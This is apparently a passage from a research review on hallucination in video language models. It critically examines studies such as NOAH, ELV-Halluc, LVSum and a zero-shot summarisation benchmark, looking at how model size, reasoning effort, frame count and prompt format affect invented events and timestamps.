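If combining evidence into a larger picture leads to invention, giving a model more time to reason might make matters worse. Because extra effort raised Gemini 3 Pro's combined score on WorldSense and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's, Wan and colleagues concluded that stronger models are better at aligning their reasoning with evidence. That sits awkwardly beside their suggestion that larger models sacrifice evidence for fluency. The table shows attribution F1 at each level of effort, on both collections:

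| Effort | 3 Flash, WorldSense | 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 3 Pro, WorldSense | 3 Pro, Video-MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.5 | 59.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Low | 65.9 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| Medium | 65.4 | 63.6 | not tested | not tested |
| High | 66.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash lost 4.6 points on WorldSense when reasoning effort rose from minimal to low, and nothing more at higher settings. The same step gained it almost as much on Video-MMMU. Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. More reasoning may hurt when a question mostly requires recognising what is on screen and help when it requires working something out, but these runs used only 100 questions per benchmark.

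Other experiments also find that the effect depends on the kind of statement. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks answers against a fully specified artificial world. Extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's perceptual error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal error rate from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Questions about causes require a model to work out what would happen next, and the researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. Filling in what happened between two shots of a video requires similar guesswork.

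For video descriptions, Gong and colleagues report a hallucination cost (lower is better) of 51.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 66.2 for Video-R1, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL. Video-R1's omission cost was also slightly higher. Training for reasoning can therefore make descriptions less faithful even when the model is no larger, although this is only one pair of models and their settings may have differed in other ways.

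Several studies of still images point to a possible cause. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), reasoning models attended less to image tokens, and more to text, than the models they were built from. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) describes the same shift when models answer step by step rather than directly. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much each new token depended on the image in captions by LLaVA, an older and much smaller model, and the measure fell from 0.39 in the first half of the captions to 0.07 in the second. Reduced attention does not always cause mistakes, however, and *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) instead identifies divergent thinking as a key cause.

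For the Gemini comparison, this mechanism would predict the opposite of what Wan and colleagues suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer answers, so its later sentences should have drifted further from the footage. Either the effect is weak in these models or the length of the hidden reasoning matters more. The paper does not report that length.

### Families of models with known sizes

Open-weight models allow a better test of size, because developers publish several sizes of the same model. The results are mixed, and most come from still images.

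Some studies contradict the claim that larger models invent more. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) tested models with true-or-false questions about images, in English and several varieties of Arabic. Larger Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models generally hallucinated less, though the improvement was more consistent for Qwen3-VL. In *No Place to Hide* (2026), a test of video hallucination, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results of seven models for open-ended description, but the sizes of newer commercial models like it are unknown.

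A larger model can also improve at some parts of a description and not others. *VI-Bench* (2026) tested how well models could reconstruct the prompts behind AI-generated videos by watching them. Larger Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models were better at recovering subjects, scenes and especially visual style, but not reliably better at recovering actions that unfold over time. A large model could therefore describe a scene richly and accurately but be unreliable about what happens in it. However, the test measures how much of the prompt a model recovers, so it does not show that the larger models invented more actions.

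Larger models are only sometimes better at reading a picture that conflicts with learned expectations. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested this with software diagrams whose arrows contradicted what their labels suggested. On one set of reversed diagrams, Qwen3 models improved with size while InternVL3.5 models got worse. On another set, most of the larger open models scored lower than the 2-billion-parameter versions.

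*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collected cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one from the same family, then retested both models with step-by-step reasoning. The smaller model still did better in 40 of 95 cases from BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, and the larger one did better in 17. On the broader MMT-Bench, the smaller model still did better in 22 of 87. Because the cases were selected for the smaller model's wins, some of its leads would have shrunk on any retest, and the counts don't show how often larger models do worse overall. The published examples include misidentifying a famous actor and choosing the wrong matching point in a second image. These are errors of perception or inference with no obvious connection to telling a story.

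The closest evidence for a pull towards coherence comes from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* They let a model reason about an image, then replaced it with a similar image with a different correct answer. They also added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. A model that looked again would notice the change, but most carried on as if the original image were still there.

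The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-235B, which is trained to reason at length before answering, scored 88.8% when it saw the replacement image from the start and 34.1% after a swap. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 39.4 points, while the 235-billion one lost about 55. Long reasoning seems to matter at least as much as size. At 32 billion parameters, the thinking version lost 48.3 points and the ordinary instruction-following version lost 17.9. The loss also doesn't rise steadily with size, since a 30-billion-parameter model lost 54.5 points, almost as many as the largest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so architecture may partly explain their losses.

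The large model could still process the new image. Its accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user explicitly asked it, in a separate message, to check again. The failure therefore came from following the text it had already written, which is how a narrative prior would work. But Shi and colleagues deliberately swapped the images in problems from mathematics and other academic subjects, and describing a video does not normally involve such a swap.

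Large models also have more learned material to fall back on. In one case from *Video-HolmesV2* (2026), Qwen3-VL-235B essentially ignored the footage and repeated the plot of the television drama it was taken from. *ProCap* (2026) compared a specialised captioning system with ChatGPT and Gemini on ten videos. Gemini described one clip as a documentary about Boko Haram and named Mohammed Yusuf and Nigeria, though the pictures established none of this. Neither comparison includes a smaller version of the same model, so they show that capable models can substitute a known story for the footage, but not that smaller ones do so less often. The NOAH experiment addresses that question more directly by testing several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on altered videos.

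## The NOAH experiment: inserting an unrelated clip into a video

Several methods for training video language models encourage them to link separate events into one continuous account. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *NOAH* that this makes descriptions more fluent but less accurate. They define the narrative prior as an inductive bias that leads a model, whatever the input, to favour coherent storylines over strict grounding in the video. On this theory, a model may invent or reinterpret an event to keep the story coherent, or leave out a real event that does not fit.

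Two advertisements illustrate this. BLIP-3-Video, a 4-billion-parameter model, invented a transition between two events when describing a resort commercial. In its description of a vacuum cleaner commercial, it omitted a noise meter that did not fit the scenes around it. A simpler possible explanation for the omission is that none of the frames given to the model showed the meter. The model received only eight frames per video in the main NOAH test and may have received the same number here.

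Examples like these cannot show what caused the error, so Lee and colleagues created the disruption themselves by inserting a clip from one video into another.

### Building the composites

The 1,000 target videos come from ActivityNet-Captions, a public collection of videos with a written description of each event. Every target has at least four separate events. The inserted clip shows one event from a different video and is 12.5% to 50% as long as the target.

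To control how well the clip fits, the researchers used CLIP, a model that converts images into vectors, to rank the candidate clips by how closely their vectors matched the target video's. They inserted the most similar, median and least similar clips at the start, middle and end of the target, one at a time. This produced nine versions of each video and 9,000 composites in total, which average 199 seconds and about six events.

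The minimum clip length was supposed to guarantee that frame sampling would not skip the clip, but it is slightly too short. A clip 12.5% as long as the target makes up only 11% of the composite, so it can fall between two of the eight evenly spaced frames, which are 12.5% of the composite apart.

### Scoring descriptions and answers

A judge model, GPT-4o, splits each description into events and compares them with the written list for that composite. Three rates follow, each averaged over the set C of all descriptions:

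$$\text{Event hallucination}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\text{unsupported events in } c}{\text{all events in } c}$$

$$\text{Event omission}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\text{original events missing from } c}{\text{original events in the video}}$$

$$\text{Inserted-event omission}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\text{inserted events missing from } c}{\text{inserted events in the video}}$$

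Suppose the kitchen video has five events and the researchers insert a clip of a man waxing skis. A model writes a description with six events, two of them unsupported. The description covers three of the five kitchen events and doesn't mention the skis, so it scores 2/6 for event hallucination, 2/5 for event omission and 1 for inserted-event omission.

The judge never watches the video, so it counts a correctly described action as a hallucination if the written list omits it. Its instructions also exclude spatial relationships, static layouts, on-screen text and inferred emotions. NOAH's description scores therefore provide little evidence about the invented layouts that Wan and colleagues had in mind. For example, the judge would probably ignore a false claim that two men share a table.

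Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge. Gemini usually found fewer errors but ranked the models similarly, with most correlations above 0.95. Both judges used the same written lists, so their agreement does not rule out mistakes in those lists.

Three sets of yes-or-no questions accompany the descriptions:

- Existence questions ask whether the inserted event is present in the video, and ask the same about an event that is not there. There are 36,000 of them, half phrased in terms of absence.
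- Temporal questions ask whether the inserted event comes directly before or after a neighbouring one. There are 18,000.
- Narrative questions ask about false events that people wrote to fit the composite's storyline, alongside real events from the same video. There are 1,224, built from 306 false events.

A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25% and always answering "yes" would score zero. GPT-4o scored 14.8% on temporal questions, which Lee and colleagues attribute to imperfect temporal reasoning under narrative priors. A score that far below chance suggests that GPT-4o often gave the same answer to both questions, which could come from a bias towards "yes" or "no" rather than from narrative priors.

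### Results, and what size changes

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models and two commercial ones, all of which have since been succeeded by newer models. Among the open-weight models, event hallucination ranged from 0.223 to 0.524 and inserted-event omission from 0.330 to 0.859. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 0.097 for hallucination and 0.191 for omission, but 44% of its descriptions still contained at least one unsupported event. Its lead may partly come from the event lists, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had refined.

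Four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL bear directly on whether larger models invent more:

| Size | Event hallucination, GPT-4o judge | Event hallucination, Gemini judge | Event omission | Inserted-event omission | Narrative questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.329 | 0.234 | 0.464 | 0.469 | 0.356 |
| 7B | 0.223 | 0.163 | 0.373 | 0.351 | 0.536 |
| 32B | 0.223 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.330 | 0.592 |
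| 72B | 0.247 | 0.183 | 0.393 | 0.344 | 0.796 |

(The omission columns use the GPT-4o judge.)

The smallest model invented the most by a clear margin, so invention does not generally grow with size. Models above 7 billion parameters did not improve further. The 72B model had a slightly higher hallucination rate than the 7B model under both judges. The 32B model tied with the 7B model and did better than the 72B model when GPT-4o was the judge, but did worse than both when Gemini was. These increases are weak evidence that larger models have a stronger narrative prior, because Lee and colleagues did not run the Qwen models on the uncut originals, and the larger models might invent slightly more in any video.

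The 32B model's omission rate is probably low because its descriptions are longer. With GPT-4o as judge, it had the same event hallucination rate as the 7B model, but 74% of its descriptions contained at least one unsupported event, compared with 67% of the 7B model's. This difference would be expected if its descriptions each contained more events.

Accuracy on the narrative questions more than doubled from 3B to 72B. The 72B model was therefore much better than the 3B model at rejecting a plausible false event when asked about it, but no better than the 7B model at keeping unsupported events out of its own descriptions. Shi and colleagues found a similar gap with swapped images, where a large model recovered once a user told it to check again. One skill can also improve while the other declines. Between the 2B and 7B versions of Video-LLaMA3, event hallucination improved from 0.358 to 0.274,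 but accuracy on narrative questions fell from 0.304 to 0.154.

### The controlled comparison

The rates above mix errors caused by the insertion with errors the models would have made anyway. To separate them, Lee and colleagues gave three older 7-billion-parameter models eight frames from each original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. They also showed each model eight frames from the clip alone. The percentages in the table are relative changes.

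| Model | Event hallucination, original → composite | Event omission, original → composite | Inserted-event omission, clip alone → composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 0.483 → 0.523 (+8%) | 0.764 → 0.792 (+4%) | 0.808 → 0.907 (+12%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.463 → 0.479 (+3%) | 0.699 → 0.678 (−3%) | 0.684 → 0.830 (+21%) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.249 → 0.266 (+6%) | 0.522 → 0.469 (−10%) | 0.560 → 0.584 (+4%) |

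Accuracy on the existence questions also fell by 11 to 14% when the clip was inserted into a composite video. One model omitted more of the original events and two omitted fewer, which the theory does not predict. Lee and colleagues suggest that a narrative prior may sometimes help a model understand the original content.

The hallucination rate rose slightly in all three models, by 1.6 to 4 percentage points. For Video-LLaVA, the insertion raised the rate in 33% of cases and lowered it in 28%. The corresponding figures for the other two models seem to contain copying errors, since their omission rows are identical. The set-up can affect the rate more than the insertion does. With eight frames per composite, LLaVA-NeXT-Video has an event hallucination rate of 0.514 in the main results and 0.431 in the frame-count experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

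### Position, similarity and number of frames

Video-LLaVA's errors depended most on where the clip was inserted. Clips at the end often led it to hallucinate and to omit original events, while it tended to leave out clips at the start or in the middle. LLaVA-OneVision's errors depended more on similarity. It hallucinated and omitted more when the clip closely resembled the target, and often ignored the clip itself. The *NOAH* project page reports stronger effects for end and high-similarity insertions, but the first finding fits Video-LLaVA better and the second fits LLaVA-OneVision better.

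LLaVA-OneVision dropped the most similar clips most often, which is awkward for the theory. A model that drops events because they disrupt the story, as in the vacuum-cleaner commercial, should drop the least similar clips most often. A model that merges two similar events into one would produce the observed pattern without any preference for stories. Which explanation is right also affects how to classify the error. Huang and colleagues list NOAH among the tests for fabrication driven by context, but their scheme treats the merging of separate scenes as distortion.

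More frames generally reduced errors. Going from 8 to 64 frames lowered mPLUG-Owl3's event hallucination from 0.367 to 0.215 and its inserted-event omission from 0.572 to 0.336. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's hallucination rate also fell, from 0.431 to 0.367, but it omitted the inserted clip about three quarters of the time at every setting. Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely more on narrative priors when they have fewer frames. But fewer frames also show less of the video. Without matching runs on the original videos, we can't tell whether the insertion caused more errors at 8 frames than at 64.

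### Word probabilities during decoding

Lee and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the writing process. At each step t, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token w. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far these probabilities shift when the composite V_c replaces the original V_o:

$$D_{KL}^{t}=\sum_{w}p(w\mid V_o)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid V_o)}{p(w\mid V_c)}$$

The divergence is zero if the insertion doesn't change the probabilities. If "pours" and "drops" have probabilities of 80% and 20% with the original video and 50% each with the composite, the divergence is 0.19, using natural logarithms.

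Averaged over 100 random samples, Video-LLaVA's divergence stayed low unless the clip was inserted at the end. In that case, the early part of the description shifted more than the later part. LLaVA-OneVision's divergence was higher wherever the clip was inserted, and it stayed high throughout the description when the clip was in the middle or at the end.

NOAH interprets Video-LLaVA's low values as a sign that the model ignored the clip to preserve its story, and LLaVA-OneVision's sustained shift as a sign that the narrative prior reshaped the whole description. Both a small shift and a large one therefore count in favour of the theory. But a model's word probabilities must also change if it correctly reports the new clip, and they will change little if it barely registers one extra frame. The divergence shows how sensitive a model is to the insertion, and neither result requires a narrative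 prior.

### Other explanations for the errors

The comparison of inserted-event omission has two confounds. The model gets eight frames of the clip when the clip is shown alone but only one when it is part of the composite, so it may omit the event because most of the evidence is missing. The composite also has about six events to describe instead of one, and a short description has to leave something out.

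The runs with more frames allow a rough check of whether lost frames explain the omissions. When 64 frames cover a composite, about seven or more should come from the inserted clip, nearly as many as in the clip-alone condition. LLaVA-NeXT-Video still omitted the clip 75.7% of the time, against 68.4% when given the clip alone, so lost frames probably do not explain the whole effect for this model. The effect disappears for LLaVA-OneVision, which with 32 frames omitted the clip from 41.7% of composites, well below its 56.0% for the clip alone.

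Gong and colleagues' video systems coped well with missing frames, but accuracy fell more clearly when frames in the correct stretch were replaced with others from at least a minute away in the same video. This makes competition from the surrounding footage a plausible cause of the omissions in NOAH. However, competing footage can mislead a model whether or not the footage forms a story, and these systems answered specific questions instead of writing descriptions.

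The hallucination comparison is cleaner, since the composite keeps all eight original frames. But the composite also contains an extra event that the model must describe from a single frame, and any error about that event counts as a hallucination. Suppose LLaVA-OneVision writes five events for each original video and adds a sixth in the 42% of composites where it mentions the clip. If it gets that sixth event wrong half the time, its hallucination rate rises from 0.249 to about 0.267, which matches the whole observed increase even if the model invents no links between events. Counting errors about the inserted clip separately from invented links would show which caused the increase, as would a control in which the ninth frame comes from an event in the original video.

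Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to isolate errors caused purely by narrative priors, and that artefacts make the composites look less natural than real footage. They argue that television series with frequent scene changes and advertisements with rapid transitions are also edited from several events, and they call for tests on more natural material. This answers the objection to abrupt cuts but is less convincing about unrelated content, because an editor normally puts two shots together for a reason. A model that expects neighbouring shots to be connected will always be wrong about a NOAH clip, even though the same expectation is often right for a television drama.

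The experiment also did not measure fluency, or compare a model trained for continuity with an otherwise identical one trained without it. The narrative prior, a preference for coherent stories, is therefore inferred from the pattern of errors. NOAH shows that an unrelated clip makes descriptions somewhat worse, but it does not establish that this preference is the reason.

### Tests without splices

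Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ELV-Halluc*, used 200 unaltered YouTube videos, averaging 11 minutes, that contain several distinct events on one theme, such as the items in a news broadcast. They took correct captions and changed one detail, either to something from another event in the same video or to something that appears nowhere in it. A model had to accept the correct caption and reject the altered one. If it fails more often on details borrowed from the same video, it is probably mixing up events. The researchers express this as a ratio, where In and Out are accuracy on borrowed and on wholly invented details:

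$$\text{Mixing ratio}=\frac{\text{Out}-\text{In}}{1-\text{In}}$$

Average accuracy for the four Qwen2.5-VL models, from 3B to 72B, was 7.4%, 18.1%, 17.7% and 32.0%, while the mixing ratio was 4.5%, 8.8%, 0.2% and 5.8%. Lu and colleagues suspect that extra reinforcement learning explains the 32B model's unusually low ratio. Across six sizes of InternVL3, accuracy also rose with size, while mixing followed no consistent trend. Larger models were better at rejecting false captions overall but not reliably better at keeping events apart.

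For most models, sampling more frames raised both accuracy and mixing, so missing evidence can't be the only cause of these errors. The conference version of *ELV-Halluc* (2026) adds Qwen3-VL and finds that models with less mixing tend to be better at locating moments in time (rank correlation 0.74). This suggests that the models have trouble tracking when things happen, which is a different weakness from a bias toward descriptions that make a good story.

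A newer test avoids splices by generating the whole video. Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Perception Collides with Priors*, made 984 clips of eight or ten seconds in which an impossible event, such as a banana turning into a phone, occurs between an ordinary beginning and ending. Asked to pick out what happened from four options, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.1%. Qwen3-VL-Flash managed 30.6% and InternVL3.5 28.8%, barely above chance, though both scored 96.7% on normal videos. (People scored 100%, but only because the researchers had discarded every item that people got wrong.)

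Other models erred in the opposite direction. LLaVA-Video identified the impossible event 72.6% of the time, but scored only 27.7% when instructed to ignore the video and use common sense. So not all video language models are biased towards expected events. The events in this test defy physics and common sense rather than a storyline, so the test is relevant to learned expectations in general.

Prompting InternVL3.5 to reason step by step lowered its score on what happened from 28.8% to 13.1%. Replacing the video with a detailed written account raised the score to 99.2%. The model could handle an impossible event described in words, so its errors came from failing to extract the event from the frames or from giving the frames too little weight relative to learned expectations.

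## Timeline summaries: invented times and evenly spaced events

The models in the NOAH experiment could describe a video without giving any times, but a model asked for a timeline has to give a time for every event, whether or not it can tell when the event happened.

Cagliero, Vaiani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Challenges in Zero-Shot Video Summarization with Video LLMs*, gave such requests to four open models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters: Video-ChatGPT, VideoLLaMA2, Video-LLaVA and VTimeLLM. VTimeLLM specialises in locating events in time. The benchmark has 100 videos, 20 from each of five public collections, lasting from 7 seconds to just over 16 minutes. Three people annotated each video.

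The researchers asked for five kinds of summary: plain text, a list of the main events, a timeline, events grouped by place, and events with both a place and a time. Some prompts included a template to fill in, such as a start time, an end time and an event, while others left the format open.

### What counts as an invented time

Cagliero and colleagues sorted the faults into seven classes:

- missing timestamps
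- missing time ranges
- invented times, which include impossible ones such as "10:65 p.m."
- regular division, where events fall on an unnaturally even beat ("at minute 2", "at minute 4")
- fragmented or repeated entries
- departures from the template
- needless remarks about camera movement

No class covers invented places. The researchers instead checked places against the annotators' lists.

Software that finds times in text, pattern matching and a language model, LLaMA 3.1 70B, detected the faults. As described, these tools read only the summary. They can recognise an impossible time, but a false "1:40" looks just like a true one, so the count of invented times probably leaves out many that are merely wrong. These are the main counts for prompts with a template:

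| Model | Missing timestamps | Invented times | Regular divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 144 | 0 | 56 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 65 | 0 | 135 |
| Video-LLaVA | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| VTimeLLM | 108 | 63 | 92 |
| Total | 417 | 131 | 383 |

(The paper's main table prints higher figures for Video-ChatGPT, but only these add up to its totals. The researchers evaluated 1,140 summaries without stating how many came from each type of prompt, so the counts don't convert into rates.)

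Video-ChatGPT invented no times, but it also left them out most often, which gave it fewer chances to invent any. VideoLLaMA2 also invented none, which is more impressive because it left out the fewest. However, it produced the most regular divisions, so its times were well formed but often suspiciously even. VTimeLLM invented almost as many times as Video-LLaVA, despite its specialised training.

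The appendix gives a second set of counts, labelled in one place as coming from prompts without a template and in another as coming from all prompts. If the first label is right, removing the template hardly affected invented times (140 without it, 131 with it), which is how Cagliero and colleagues interpret the result. The second label seems more likely to be right, because both sets contain 907 departures from the template, and prompts without a template can't produce any. In that case, the prompts without a template added 600 missing timestamps and only nine invented times. The models would then have invented times mainly when the prompt required them, and otherwise mostly left them out.

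### A beat of ten seconds

In one published timeline, Video-LLaVA described a man cleaning a lawn-mower tyre in six entries, each exactly ten seconds long, ending at 1:00, but an object detector found objects in the same video after 3:00. When the prompt also asked for places, Video-LLaVA wrote that the video ended at "00:20:00". Read as hours, minutes and seconds, that is 20 minutes, which is longer than any video in the benchmark.

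The events in a regularly divided timeline may be real, although Cagliero and colleagues define regular division as the fabrication of events. The man holds a bottle, sprays the tyre and picks up a tool, which are all plausible steps in cleaning it. A model that receives evenly spaced frames and describes them in turn could easily produce evenly spaced entries, with the events in the right order and only the times wrong. The counts don't show whether a model invented only the times or the events as well.

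### Borrowing times from an action recogniser

The researchers next added the output of other software to the prompt. A scene splitter listed the cuts, an object detector listed the visible objects, and an action recogniser listed actions with their start and end times. LLaMA 3.1 70B then chose the best version of each summary. For the 400 timelines, it chose the version with actions 176 times, the plain prompt 114 times, scenes 71 times and objects 34 times, with five ties. For summaries that needed both times and places, it chose the plain prompt 174 times and the version with actions 139 times.

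Without the recogniser's list, 15 to 40% of the summaries that should have contained times had none. With the list, the share fell to 10% or less in most cases. The average timing error fell to 8 to 11% of the video's length on three of the five collections, a level Cagliero and colleagues call acceptable. It remained a problem on Epic-Kitchens, a set of long first-person cooking videos.

In the three-minute kitchen clip, an error of 8 to 11% would be 14 to 20 seconds. A timeline with an entry every 30 seconds that put each event at the nearest entry would be at least as close, because no event would be off by more than 15 seconds. A small average error therefore does not rule out evenly spaced times.

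The paper's main example is a video of somebody feeding pigeons. Video-LLaVA's original timeline contained no times, but plausibly described a person offering a sandwich or wrap to pigeons on the ground. With the recogniser's list, the timeline became a series of timed labels: making a sandwich, feeding birds twice, walking the dog, making tea and feeding birds again. Cagliero and colleagues call this version correct.

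That is doubtful. The dog walk lasts three seconds and the tea two, both in the middle of feeding the pigeons. The recogniser also made a mistake in the tyre video, where it detected one second of "cleaning gutters". The new timeline looks copied from the recogniser's labels, so Video-LLaVA may have gained accurate times for the birds and also two events that never happened. The example does show that the model could use irregular times when given them.

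Cagliero and colleagues expect larger models to avoid some of these errors, but Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models invent more. Cagliero and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, so this benchmark provides no evidence for either view.

### LVSum: long videos and newer models

In *LVSum*, Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models on 72 videos that lasted 10 to 55 minutes and averaged 16. The videos cover 13 categories, including lectures, podcasts and news reports. Up to ten people per video marked the most important segments, described each one and rated its importance from 1 to 3. Their selections could total at most 15% of the running time.

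Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B received the same task. (One passage names Sonnet 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, but the results tables list Opus.) Each model got 96 evenly spaced frames, a list of the frames' times and a timestamped transcript. For a 16-minute video, that is one frame every ten seconds.

To score timing, the researchers gave every second of the video an importance rating, first from the model's summary and then from the human ones. Kendall's τ compares the two ratings over all pairs of seconds. A pair agrees if both ratings put the same second higher. Leaving aside a correction for ties:

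$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Spearman's ρ, the other correlation in the study, gave almost the same values. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on two measures. Content relevance compares a summary with a human one, and modality coherence measures how well each description matches the footage in its stated interval.

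| | Kendall's τ | Content relevance | Modality coherence | Share of video selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.134 | 2.77 | 3.88 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.101 | 3.03 | 3.90 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.089 | 3.28 | 4.32 | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.064 | 2.40 | 3.90 | 56% |
| Random segments | 0.013 | 2.14 | 3.91 | 18% |
| Evenly spaced segments | 0.003 | 2.30 | 3.87 | 18% |

Opus 4.5 reached about 75% of the human score, but this does not mean its times were 75% as accurate, because a model that times every event perfectly but chooses different events would get a low τ. People agreed with each other very little. If two people each select 10% of a video, and we ignore their ratings, a correlation of 0.134 means each picks about 22% of the seconds the other picked, compared with 10% by chance.

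Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary of a music video missed the tempo changes that people had marked but scored 0.099, above the model's average. The evenly spaced segments are a more informative comparison. They scored almost zero, lower than all three models.

Modality coherence does not separate good timing from bad, since random segments scored 3.91 and human summaries 3.88, yet it should be the best measure for catching a real event with the wrong time. The highest score, 4.32, also went to the model that acted as judge. Content relevance has a similar weakness, since the judge rated summaries from two of the models above those written by people.

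Qwen3-VL-235B selected more than half of each video on average, despite the 15% limit. Long intervals make a timeline less useful, but they make its times easier to get right. Placing the limit at the end of the prompt, after the transcript and frames, cut the share selected to 45% and raised τ from 0.064 to 0.074.

Transcripts helped more than frames in all three models:

| Input | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
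|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.046 |
| Transcript only | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Both | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.064 |

One possible reason is that a timestamped transcript puts a time beside the words that describe an event, so the model can copy it. With frames, the model has to recognise the event and then match its frame to a separate list of times. However, the transcript also has an advantage in content, since much of what matters in a lecture or podcast is spoken. More frames helped Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, raising its τ from 0.036 with 24 frames to 0.056 with 64, but τ barely changed from there up to 128 frames.

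### Timing gets worse as videos get longer

A system can have trouble with timing even if it never writes a time. Zhong, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWNAR*, built a narrator that processes video as it arrives and decides at each frame whether to write a sentence. The moment of writing serves as the timestamp. The researchers converted these moments into segments and compared them with human ones, counting a match when the overlap, measured by IoU, was at least 0.5. These are the results on Epic-Kitchens, in percent:

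| Video length | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes | 57.1 | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| 2–4 minutes | 48.5 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| 4–8 minutes | 44.1 | 17.8 | 23.2 |
| 8 minutes or more | 41.4 | 12.8 | 16.9 |

Recall fell by 61% and precision by 27%, so the system mainly missed more segments. Zhong and colleagues blame compounding errors, because each new sentence depends on the system's earlier ones. When they replaced those earlier sentences with the correct narrations, the system predicted the right words about equally well at every video length. But its average timing difference still rose from 1.75 on the shortest videos to 3.33 on the longest, with most of the increase coming just beyond two minutes. Compounding errors therefore don't fully explain the timing problem.

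*SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) compared timing with understanding of content more directly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 81.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly for videos under 5 minutes, 82.8% for those of 5 to 20 minutes and 79.5% for longer ones. When asked to locate events, it reached an IoU of 0.5 in 50.6%, 26.0% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. The multiple-choice score stayed about level as videos got longer, while the score for locating events fell. Locating an event is harder than choosing from five options, but that alone does not explain the different trends.

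Radwan and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of tracking events over long periods. That explanation fits poorly with their set-up, which cut the videos into clips of at most three minutes for both tasks. The time scale did change between the tasks. A clip might run from 500 to 680 seconds of the full video, and the model had to give its answer in the full video's time.

Some open models restarted the clock at zero. UniMoE-2.0, with 33 billion parameters, did so in 39.4% of its predictions, but correcting the error raised its success rate by only 1.1 points. Gemini 3 Pro made the same error 0.2% of the time, and the cause of its decline is unclear.

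### A slot to fill and no record of time

These cases suggest another explanation for invented times, which is that the model has a poor record of when things happened but the prompt requires a number, so it gives one that looks normal. *Your VLM Already Knows When* (2026) argues that models asked for a timestamp fall back on typical values and give them with high confidence. In tests on Charades-STA, a set of short indoor videos, the researchers instead asked yes-or-no questions about separate clips. The model's scores ranked the clip with the event above another clip in 80.5% of pairs. The model could often recognise the event but was much worse at writing down its time.

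*Learning to Refuse* (2025) describes a simple form of slot-filling, in which existing models for locating events return a segment even when the event is not in the video, because their design assumes the event is always present.

The format in which a model outputs times also affects how accurately it locates events. Jin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?*, trained five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with three output formats: ordinary digits, special tokens for time, and a probability distribution over the length of the video. The distribution was the most accurate overall. A narrative prior does not easily explain this result, because there is no reason the output format would change a model's tendency to produce a coherent story.

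Giving models explicit timestamps also helps. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) attached a time to every pose in recordings of human movement, which raised F1 for locating movements from 78.6% to 97.5%. That system received body poses instead of video frames, but written timestamps also helped video models in the *Know-Show* tests.

Several of Cagliero and colleagues' results support slot-filling over the narrative prior. An impossible time such as "10:65 p.m." doesn't make a story more coherent, and neither does a new event every ten seconds. We would expect even spacing from a model that has information about the order of events but not their times. When prompts asked for both a place and a time, the models tended to give the place and neglect the time. A single frame can show a kitchen, but not that the time is 1:12 unless something in the frame marks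 it.

An expected order of events can still determine the time a model gives. In a case from *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026), a user asked where they had thrown the dust. The model reasoned that this "would be towards the end of the video", but it happened in the middle. Throwing dust away is a natural last step in cleaning, so the assumed order led to the wrong time.

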